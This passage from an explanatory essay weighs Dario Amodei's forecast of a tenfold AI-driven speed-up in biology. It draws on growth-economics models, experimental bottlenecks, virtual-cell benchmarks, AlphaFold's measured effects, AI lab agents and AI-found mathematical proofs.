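Research may also slow down because each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors, including Charles Jones, published the best-known evidence for this in 2020. As Kording and Marinescu explain, Bloom's team studied the whole economy and particular fields, including computer chips, agriculture and medicine. The team found that the number of researchers kept rising, but each researcher produced less progress.

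Jones and Tonetti use that work to set how hard ideas are to find in their model. With the value they chose, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research to keep it growing at the same percentage rate. Benjamin Jones allows for the same effect through the term called A here in his formula. His multiples describe the speed-up at the moment AI improves, and he expects the longer-run effect on growth rates to be smaller.

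This makes Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speedup more demanding than it sounds. He predicts the progress that human biologists would have made over 50 to 100 years, and they would have done more research each year. If research grew by 3% a year, about as fast as the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model, the next 50 years of research would equal roughly 116 years at today's rate. To fit that into 5 years, AI would have to raise the rate of research to about 23 times today's. Fitting 100 years into 10 would require about 64 times today's rate.

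Under Benjamin Jones's formula with θ = −1, AI would have to take over at least 69% or 81% of human research tasks, depending on the speed-up. These figures are rough. The required share would be lower if human research stopped growing, perhaps because populations shrank, and higher if many AI researchers duplicated one another's work.

### Low and moderate forecasts of growth

Economists have used similar reasoning to forecast growth in rich economies, with very different results. Daron Acemoglu of MIT is at the low end. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the following decade, or less than 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and arrived at 0.7 points a year, in the same range as Cowen's guess of half a point.

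*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews this literature, explains that forecasts are low because they assume companies can profitably automate only a limited share of tasks. Most measurements of how much AI saves also come from tasks that are fairly easy for it, and harder tasks that depend on context are expected to bring smaller savings. This reasoning was sensible for the AI available in 2024, but it is now a poor basis for forecasting a whole decade because AI agents can do many of the tasks that looked hard then. The forecasts also did not address powerful AI as Amodei defines it.

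Jones and Tonetti allow for more capable AI and still find modest effects at first. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, their model implies that total output would rise by less than 1%. If AI did the same for all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by about 19%. This gain is smaller than the one Benjamin Jones finds for research, partly because Jones and Tonetti leave the resources for the remaining tasks unchanged, while the laboratory in his model moves the money it saves to the tasks that still need people.

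Economists call the remaining tasks "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an article in which Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

Their history of automation is more encouraging for Amodei than this remark suggests. They estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. Machines improve much faster than people, so growth comes largely from moving tasks from people to machines. But they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, their lower bound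 on how much faster machines improve than people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Their draft of March 2026 has two main scenarios. In one, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. (An infinite result means that the model has broken down, since no real economy can produce an infinite amount.)

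These scenarios differ as much as many economists and AI optimists do. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) presents an earlier version of the paper as an example of economists' caution, with output 4% higher by 2040 and any growth explosion detectable only after 2100. That fairly describes the historical scenario, but the computer scenario is far from cautious.

### Whether AI can automate the bottlenecks too

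Economists who expect explosive growth can accept every formula above and still argue that AI will be able to do more tasks than it can today. If a shortage of physical labor holds back production, they expect companies to have a strong incentive to build robots, which AI will help to design. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines do all the work of production, including making more machines. In these models, the supply of workers no longer depends on the birth rate, and growth changes dramatically even without faster research.

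Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two feedback loops. Discoveries in one area of research make other areas more productive, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth explodes if the loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity (unlimited growth) within six years.

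Benjamin Jones gets much smaller numbers largely because he holds the budget and the level of knowledge fixed and looks at a single jump in AI's abilities. Davidson and colleagues let progress drive further progress. They say that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if "task automation advances sufficiently fast", and the result depends mostly on that condition. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that also treats tasks as complements. As companies in the model collect data and invest in more capital, machines become good enough at each task to replace people, and growth can keep accelerating.

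Both sides therefore agree that growth depends on how quickly the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones says that a real acceleration requires automating "the vast majority of the weak links", which delays the large gains. After hearing Jones speak, Bayesian Investor predicted in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that this automation will happen much sooner and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040, enough to double the economy in less than three years. By the time of that talk, Jones's fastest scenario had growth reaching 13% by 2040, up from almost 10% in the March draft.

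Even a few tasks that machines can never do would bring explosive economic growth to an end. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks infinitely well and can never do the other 5%. They suggest that the remaining tasks might include wiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Output in that economy rises to about 3.6 times its previous level, and growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work.

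The same problem could arise within AI research, where a feedback loop should be easiest to start. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that growth slows if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly. In this model, AI must also become cheaper to run, as well as smarter, because cheaper AI lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, much as population growth adds human researchers.

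Amodei's forecast requires AI to take over most of the tasks in biology within a few years, but it doesn't require a singularity. An economy-wide model can't show whether AI will take over those tasks.

### Research that has to happen in sequence

Benjamin Jones's model also omits serial dependence, which would slow progress even if AI did every task. In his formula, progress is proportional to the budget, so a laboratory with a thousand times as much money goes a thousand times as fast. This can't be right in general, because some experiments, like the ten one-month experiments in Amodei's example, have to be done one after another.

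*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) finds the same assumption in the standard models of explosive growth. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology" and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means for them all to work at the same time.

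The outcome depends on how fast those means improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers grows, the usual explosive result still holds.
- If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

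AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy of a model starts with everything the other copies know, and copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together. But copies of current models share biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

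Nobody yet knows which of the three cases applies, because economists have barely studied the question. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents begin to duplicate work or interfere with one another. He suggests the problem of training a small language model more efficiently, which agents can do entirely on computers. In a biology test, the agents would also have to wait for experiments on cells.

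## Why Amodei expects biological discovery to go ten times faster

Amodei's case for a tenfold speed-up in biology draws partly on his own experience as a biologist. It has six steps:

1. Powerful AI would do everything a biologist does. It would design experiments and run them by controlling laboratory robots or by telling people what to do, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. It would also invent new methods.
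2. A tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely, such as CRISPR, genome sequencing, CAR-T therapy and optogenetics (making a neuron fire by shining light on it).
3. Everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from these discoveries.
4. Their rate depends mainly on how many talented, creative researchers there are.
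5. Many of them, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time. Hundreds may be waiting.
6. Powerful AI could therefore make such discoveries at least ten times as often, which would produce the compressed 21st century.

Amodei says people misunderstand the first step more than any other. Biologists often object that AI can analyse data but can't produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that his virtual biologist would collect better data.

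A tenfold speed-up requires the third step, in which the rest of biology and medicine speeds up as much as major discoveries do. If major discoveries drive half of progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, total progress is only 5.5 times as fast.

### Whether medicine follows from better tools

Recent history gives some reason to doubt that biological discovery will go ten times faster. In an essay on biomedical progress, Markov Bio calculates that the price of sequencing DNA fell almost a hundredfold in the 12 years to 2022. Methods for studying single cells improved even faster. One technique went from 50,000 worm cells at a time in 2017 to four million human cells in 2020. American regulators were also approving more new kinds of treatment than ever, but Markov Bio concludes that medicine as a whole has not sped up to match.

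Sequencing is on Amodei's own list of major discoveries, so this is a difficulty for his argument. He could reply that treatments follow tools after a long delay, but that would be hard to reconcile with a forecast of 5 to 10 years. Markov Bio's explanation fits his forecast better. The company blames researchers' insistence on models of biology that humans can understand, and expects machine learning to make much better use of the new tools.

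It is also hard to say how much progress to credit to any one discovery. Science-Based Medicine calls CRISPR a game-changer "embedded in steady progress" in researching and engineering genes. Amodei notes that CRISPR has needed constant improvement to reach the right cells and avoid editing the wrong genes. The original discovery's share of progress looks larger if those improvements are counted as part of it. Amodei doesn't explain how he arrived at "more than half".

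### Three signs that talent is scarce

Amodei offers three reasons for thinking that talent limits the rate of major discoveries. The first is that a tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Luck alone would rarely produce repeats if laboratories were equal. If 50 discoveries were spread at random over 10,000 equal laboratories, the chance that at least one laboratory would get two or more is only about 12%. But laboratories aren't equal, and a scientist who makes one major discovery gets more money, better equipment and a choice of students, all of which help with the next one. Amodei also names no repeat discoverers, so readers can't check how common they are.

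Protein structure prediction is a better example. On his blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón quotes the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi's reaction to the first version of AlphaFold in 2018, when about ten DeepMind researchers, most of them machine learning specialists, thoroughly beat dozens of academic groups that had worked on the problem for decades. The right talent clearly made a great difference. But the DeepMind researchers could learn from protein structures that other scientists had spent decades measuring, and most problems in biology lack such data.

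Amodei's second sign is that many discoveries could have come years earlier. He writes that scientists had known since the 1980s that CRISPR was part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that they could edit genes with it. The history is less favourable to his argument. Japanese researchers noticed the odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but didn't know their purpose. In 2005, several groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, which suggested an immune system. An experiment confirmed this in 2007, and in 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues showed how to aim the system's cutting enzyme at a chosen sequence.

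The step from a suspected immune system to an editing tool took about seven years. A virtual biologist might have shortened those years, and might have spotted the match with viruses sooner. It could not have done so in 1987, because the databases contained too little viral and bacterial DNA to compare. The discovery depended on earlier progress in sequencing, so CRISPR is an example of serial dependence as well as of missed opportunity. In 1987 the repeats were one unexplained observation among many, and they look like an obvious clue only in hindsight.

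Amodei mentions the mRNA vaccines as an example of a promising idea that other scientists failed to support. Katalin Karikó struggled for years to win grants for her work on mRNA, and the University of Pennsylvania demoted her in the 1990s. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman reported a chemical change that made mRNA far less likely to provoke a harmful immune reaction. Karikó already had the talent but lacked money and support. A million more geniuses would have the same problem unless someone gave them laboratories, although AI might be better than grant committees at recognizing good ideas. Other researchers, working largely separately, developed the tiny fatty particles that the vaccines also needed to carry the mRNA into cells.

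There is also a selection problem, because journalists profile neglected scientists who turned out to be right but rarely those who were wrong.

The same problem affects the third sign, that successful projects are often "scrappy" or afterthoughts instead of massively funded efforts. Suppose that 95% of projects are cheap, and that cheap and expensive projects are equally likely to succeed. Then 95% of discoveries would come from cheap projects, and that share couldn't show whether money or ingenuity is scarcer. To find out, someone would have to count the failures as well. Amodei's list also includes an obvious exception, cheap sequencing, which followed a 15-year government programme to map the human genome and heavy investment by companies.

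### How waiting for experiments limits the speed-up

Even if talent is scarce, faster thinking has a limited effect on any one project. Imagine a project that takes ten years, 60% of it thinking and 40% waiting on experiments. AI that thought infinitely fast would eliminate six years and leave four, so the project would go only 2.5 times as fast. In general,

largest speed-up of one project = 1 ÷ share of its time spent waiting.

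A tenfold speed-up of the project would require waiting to take up no more than a tenth of its time.

The rest of the gain has to come from running many projects at once. Suppose that biologists have ten of these projects in progress and finish one a year, which matches Amodei's estimate for major discoveries. If thinking became instant, they would finish 2.5 a year. To finish ten a year, they would need 40 in progress, because each would still take four years. All 40 would be waiting on experiments, compared with an average of four today. Laboratories would therefore need ten times their current capacity, and running more copies of an AI would not provide the extra incubators or mice. Amodei suggests in a footnote that AI could choose better experiments and learn more from each round. If that halved the waiting time, five times today's capacity would be enough.

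Running projects side by side does not speed up discoveries that depend on one another. In a century, human biologists could complete ten of these ten-year projects in sequence. With instant thinking, they could complete only two and a half in a decade. AI might make as many discoveries in that decade as people would have made in the century, but it could not reach those at the end of a long chain. The forecast therefore holds only if most discoveries are independent.

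It also explains two of Amodei's statements that look inconsistent. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but "very skeptical" about 100 years in one, even though both require a speed-up of at least a hundredfold. Over 5 to 10 years, AI could run a huge number of independent projects and have time for a few failed attempts at each. In one year, none of the four-year projects would finish. Even with shorter projects, almost everything would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of microscopes and expensive laboratories. Amodei calls this delay "latency", and thinks that scientists must repeat some experiments an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. His thousand-year figure is still a stretch. At one major discovery a year, it would require about a thousand discoveries, while he thinks that hundreds are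 waiting to be made.

It is uncertain how many of these discoveries are independent. Markov Bio calls sequencing a "metatool" because scientists built many later measuring methods by converting some other feature of a cell into DNA and then sequencing it. Those methods depended on cheap sequencing, but once it existed, different laboratories could develop them in parallel. Progress under powerful AI might be similarly uneven, with many discoveries arriving together and then a delay until the next metatool.

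### McCarty's objections from the laboratory

In *Levers for Biological Progress* (2024), a reply to Amodei, Niko McCarty argues that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical and have little to do with computation. McCarty, a founding editor of Asimov Press, which published the reply, shares Amodei's hopes and agrees with much of his list of obstacles, but thinks Amodei mostly leaves out the tools that laboratories need first.

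McCarty's first example is cloning, which here means copying a piece of DNA and putting it into living cells. Nearly every experiment in molecular biology requires it, and it takes up to a week. Much of the work consists of steps that take several hours to a day each. The pace depends partly on how fast cells divide. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, but human cells divide only about once a day.

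The forecast could still hold if each round of experiments takes a week, because five years would allow about 260 rounds. A six-month experiment in mice could be run only ten times in that period. Some of the delay may be avoidable. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli* with a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or cloning genes without living cells, which could save a day or two per experiment.

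Cost limits how many experiments can run at once. Making one base (one letter) of DNA cost about $20 in 2000 and about $0.10 in 2024, but the price stopped falling in 2020 and may have risen since. A protein of 1,000 amino acids requires 3,000 bases, or about $300 of DNA. If an AI designed 100,000 such proteins, the DNA alone for testing them would cost about $30 million. A large AI company could easily pay that, but few university laboratories could.

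McCarty also thinks that scientists measure cells too poorly to predict how the cells will behave. Most methods measure only one kind of molecule at a single moment. Even *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, has hundreds of genes whose function nobody knows. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the other 60% appeared entirely normal. Better instruments could fill some of these gaps. E11 Bio, a non-profit, hopes to map every connection in a mouse's brain for under $100 million. The Wellcome Trust had estimated that this would cost $10 billion and take 17 years. Success would support Amodei's claim that ingenuity can overcome a shortage of data.

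The last objection comes from Sam Rodriques, who ran a laboratory at the Crick Institute in London and later led FutureHouse, which builds AI for science. McCarty quotes his account of a project that kept failing. After six months, his team found that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. Rodriques argues that a robot could replace people in such work only if it could pick up a dish and notice an oily residue that shouldn't be there. Until then, he expects humans to stay closely involved.

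Amodei's virtual biologist could ask a technician to look at the dish, so the leaking gasket isn't a counterexample to his first step. But technicians would then be a limiting factor. An AI running ten times as many experiments would probably encounter ten times as many leaking gaskets, and would need enough people, or sufficiently capable robots, to find them.

### Whether a simulated cell can replace experiments

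Simulation could avoid many of these problems. A virtual cell is a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or a silenced gene. In the ten-year example, a model that replaced three quarters of the experimental time would leave one year of waiting, making the project ten times as fast without new laboratories.

McCarty would love to see a virtual cell, but says scientists can't build one by computation alone because they must first learn much more from real cells. Ricón makes a similar point by comparing drug discovery with self-driving cars. Engineers could train cars on vast amounts of real driving and in simulators that closely resembled real roads. Biologists have no such simulator of the human body, and people don't take random pills to generate training data. He also quotes a promise in a 1981 magazine article that computers would spare chemists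 weeks or months of making drugs with little chance of working.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven AI models on this kind of prediction. They used an experiment in which scientists had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in human cancer cells, then measured the effect on other genes. The models could learn from all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the results for the remaining pairs. The researchers compared them with a formula that just adds the two separate effects:

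prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result with no change.

If a gene's activity (on a logarithmic scale) is 5 in untouched cells, 7 with A and 6 with B, the formula predicts 8 with both. It can't represent any interaction between A and B, but all seven models made substantially larger errors. For single genes whose alteration wasn't in the training data, no model consistently beat a prediction that every change has the average effect. The tests covered only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) also found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models, and *Systema* (2025) reported that simple averages performed about as well as leading models across ten datasets.

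A public competition the same year had similar results. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the aim as a model that can stand in for a real experiment. More than 1,200 teams predicted what would happen when scientists turned down particular genes in human stem cells. Measured by average error across all genes, almost every model did worse than the simple baseline, though Arc notes that random noise makes this measure very hard to improve. The winning team combined deep learning with ordinary statistics because its purely AI-based versions did not consistently beat statistical methods. According to Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top*, a model first described in 1970 finished 15th.

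Researchers disagree about how to score these models. In the 2025 competition, teams could raise their scores on one measure by making their predictions more extreme. *VCBench* (2026) notes that simple models match or beat deep learning in some settings, but deep learning can do better on measures that focus on the specific effects of each change. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

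Arc made the 2026 test harder and closer to what biologists need. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that scientists can't easily experiment on many important human cells, such as those that are rare or those that are diseased and don't grow properly outside the body. Teams therefore had to predict the effects of turning down genes in six types of cell without seeing results from any such experiment in those cells, though they could train their models on any other data. Illumina (2026), which makes DNA sequencing machines, announced in November that it had won with the help of its Billion Cell Atlas, a huge collection of experimental data. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the winning score as 0.4399 and reports in its headline that the top seven teams all looked to real experiments for answers.

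This fits an earlier finding by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues that training on large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, whereas training on the results of real experiments clearly improved predictions. For now, better virtual cells seem to require more laboratory work, as McCarty expected, although results from cells that are easy to study may eventually replace some experiments on cells that are hard to grow.

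Amodei's virtual biologist can run real experiments, so his tenfold estimate doesn't require virtual cells. He mentions simulations only as a more optimistic possibility that might reduce how many rounds human trials need. Simulations would have to be accurate as well as fast. Ricón quotes a 2022 commentary in which Scannell and colleagues found that, in the search for antibacterial drugs, testing a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 had been more productive than screening about ten million against isolated targets in the late 1990s and early 2000s. A virtual cell that tested millions of compounds but predicted their effects on patients poorly could have the same weakness.

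## What AlphaFold and later systems have done to the pace of discovery

Virtual cells can't yet replace most experiments, but AI predictions have already replaced one kind of laboratory measurement. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. DeepMind released the second version in July 2021, so economists have had several years to study what happened when a slow, expensive step in biology became almost free.

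### How AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Scientists can cheaply work out the order of the amino acids from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. The most common method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out the shape from the resulting pattern. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, write that solving one structure can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. In about fifty years, scientists had solved some 150,000 different structures, covering less than 0.1% of the proteins whose sequences they knew.

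A computer can't try every shape a protein might take. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, so testing ten trillion of them every second would take about 10³⁴ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

AlphaFold narrows the search by comparing related proteins from different species, which usually fold in similar ways although their sequences differ. If the amino acids at two positions tend to change together as the proteins evolve, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one often works only with a matching change in the other. AlphaFold learned to turn many such clues into a shape by training on structures scientists had already solved.

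Those structures were available because laboratories had been depositing them in a free public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the early 1970s. The field also had an agreed test, held every two years since 1994, in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and the judges treat 90 as equal to an experiment. The winning teams' averages rarely exceeded 40 until 2016. DeepMind scored nearly 60 in 2018 and nearly 90 in 2020. Few other biological problems have both decades of clean public data and a clear measure of success, so AlphaFold is probably a favourable example of what AI can do in biology. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains.

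DeepMind published 365,000 structures predicted by AlphaFold in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. From 2017 to early 2024, laboratories deposited about 8,500 protein structures a year, according to Hill and Stein's data, which exclude near-duplicates and the Covid virus. At that rate, laboratories would have needed over 23,000 years to solve 200 million. The output of one stage of research is a poor measure of progress in biology as a whole, because AlphaFold compressed far more than a century of this work and medicine plainly did not advance by as much.

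### What biologists did with the predictions

Hill and Stein found that the predictions have not replaced experiments. Laboratories kept depositing structures at almost the same rate after July 2021, and leading journals kept publishing them. Researchers did not shift toward proteins that AlphaFold predicts badly. They used the predictions to make experiments easier. X-ray data are much simpler to interpret with a similar structure as a starting point, which unusual proteins often lacked. By early 2024, AlphaFold provided the starting point for more than half of the unusual structures that researchers solved using one.

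Experiments are still useful partly because the predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold also tends to show a protein in its default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape it takes with a drug attached. Hill and Stein add that structural biologists may just want to keep doing the work they are good at.

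To measure AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins that already had an experimental structure with proteins that did not. AlphaFold gave researchers much more new information about the unsolved proteins, so if missing structures had been holding research back, work on those proteins should have grown faster. In the published version of their paper, Hill and Stein estimate that basic research on them rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on the solved proteins. The effect seems to be growing, since NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) gives a figure of more than 35% for 2024. Research on unsolved proteins was already growing slightly faster before AlphaFold, so the estimates depend on removing that trend correctly.

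They then looked for the same pattern in an early step of drug discovery, when chemists test whether small molecules attach to a protein. They found no significant increase for the previously unsolved proteins. This result is less certain because the data are noisy and many company tests are never published. But a delay would make sense, since biologists must learn what an unfamiliar protein does in a disease before anyone has a reason to target it with a drug.

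Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared researchers who built on AlphaFold with others in structural biology. Those building on it:

- submitted 45–49% more experimental structures
- published 2.5% more papers as individuals and 5.1% more as laboratories
- were 22.6–34.2% more likely to have a patent cite their work, a range that also covers individual papers.

Clinical studies were about twice as likely to cite a paper linked to AlphaFold as an ordinary paper in the field. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights that result, but the researchers and laboratories themselves saw no significant increase in clinical citations. Many steps also remain between a citation in a clinical study and a treatment. Of nearly 41,000 papers that cited AlphaFold directly, 267 were clinical.

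These comparisons can't prove that AlphaFold caused the differences, because the scientists who adopted it may already have been more productive or better funded. Other leading new methods in structural biology had similar effects on papers and patents. Google DeepMind supported the study, but the Innovation Growth Lab, which carried it out, says it kept full control of the methods.

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, estimate that AlphaFold raised experimental deposits by 41% for proteins it could predict fully, which seems to contradict Hill and Stein's finding that the rate of experiments barely changed. But their method compares well-predicted proteins with poorly predicted ones, so some of the increase could be a shift from one group to the other. If laboratories solved 500 proteins in each group and then moved to 585 well-predicted and 415 poorly predicted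 ones, the first number would be 41% larger than the second, but the total would still be 1,000.

None of these studies shows that AlphaFold has shortened the time to a treatment, and it would be surprising if one did, because Hill and Stein estimate that a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from early discovery to approval. A drug developed from a prediction as soon as it was released in July 2021 would therefore normally be approved between 2031 and 2036, the same window Amodei once gave for his whole list of medical advances.

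The modest effects so far don't refute Amodei's tenfold forecast, because AlphaFold does one research task and the forecast is about AI that would do nearly all of them. If finding structures had taken 5% of a research budget, and AlphaFold had made it free and perfect, Benjamin Jones's formula for bottlenecks would give a speed-up of 1 ÷ 0.95², or about 11%. An increase of 15 to 40% in basic research on the affected proteins is respectable by that standard.

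### AI agents and automated laboratories

Newer AI systems attempt several research tasks in a row. The best-known example is the search that found the enzyme system Anthropic announced in September 2026. According to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's scientists told Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents then ran for 21.5 hours without human input. One planned and carried out each task while another reviewed it. They examined about 200,000 groups of enzymes and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

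The discovery came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before filing a report. The enzyme's gene, which comes from a virus that infects bacteria, sits beside a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats. CRISPR has a similar layout, and the few known systems that share these features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. Anthropic therefore hopes the new one might do something useful.

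Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, that it works on those RNAs, or that anyone could edit a gene with it, and these questions require experiments. The group had existed since the spring, so the search, which took less than a day, was a small part of the project.

Researchers also dispute whether the system was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) gives the account of a University of Copenhagen specialist, who said that the finding matched his own team's work and that the team had been showing that work to Claude. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) mentions researchers who say they have studied the same structures since 2022. If Claude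 found the system independently, even a rediscovery would show that it can search quickly. The example would be much weaker evidence that AI can make discoveries alone if Claude relied on the Copenhagen team's work.

AI has produced a working gene-cutting enzyme in research led by people. Jennifer Doudna's team used AI protein design to create a relative of the CRISPR enzymes that does not exist in nature, and showed that it can bind and cut DNA, as Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* describes.

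Some laboratories have connected AI to robots, so that the results of one experiment determine the next. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot originally built for drug discovery. Wik (2026) reports in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* that the system identified questions about brewer's yeast, recommended experiments and evaluated the results with minimal human help. Yeast is convenient to study because it grows quickly and biologists know a lot about it.

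Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* (October 2026) describes a similar project. Its agents design molecules, test them with a liquid-handling robot, read the results and revise the next round. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, explains that software tracks the robot arm's position, the liquid in each well and the supply of pipette tips, and checks each command for problems such as collisions before the robot moves. In one test involving the protein myoglobin, the system concluded that it had found a better molecule, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

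That correction is encouraging, because an AI working only on a computer would have kept the false result. But Google calls the system a research prototype, and people still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that such supervision is common, and the problem resembles Sam Rodriques's leaking gasket.

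Agents save more time on analysis. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026), in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery*, report that their system took minutes to complete analyses that they say take people months. Experts evaluated it in five case studies. In one, it used proteins in blood plasma to build a model that predicted survival in a group of patients whose data it had not seen. Scientists still chose the questions, and other people had already collected the data. Mackenzie, in *Early Verdicts on Claude Science*, found that scientists liked many features of Anthropic's workbench for researchers but thought its reasoning needed work.

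### Mathematics without experiments

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains why mathematics is easier to speed up than biomedicine. A computer can often check a proposed mathematical solution immediately and at almost no cost, so AI can generate many candidates and keep the good ones. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each usually answers only part of the question. Laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but Zitnik describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal".

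The local smoothing conjecture is the clearest example of compressed progress so far. The conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, had been open since 1991. OpenAI announced a proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Its models found the proof on October 18 and translated it the next day into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

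These results don't give an exact speed-up because nobody knows when people would have proved them. Still, within weeks AI settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and a tenfold speed-up now looks modest for this field. The work required no experiments, so waiting for them didn't limit its pace. Copies of an AI could also work on many approaches at once using only computers.

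People now do more of their work after the discovery. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a much faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, another problem that had been open for decades. In a passage that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas and that they had verified, simplified and clarified them.

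Such results will directly help biology only where it lacks mathematics or algorithms. They matter to Amodei's forecast mainly because they remove the doubt about whether AI can have ideas that the best human specialists have missed. The remaining doubts are mostly about experiments, trials and what people do with the results.

### GNoME and the paper that MIT disavowed

Materials science is a useful comparison because, as in biology, someone has to make and test whatever the computer proposes. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, of which about 380,000 were the most stable. The company equated this to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge, a bolder comparison than Amodei's century of progress in a decade.

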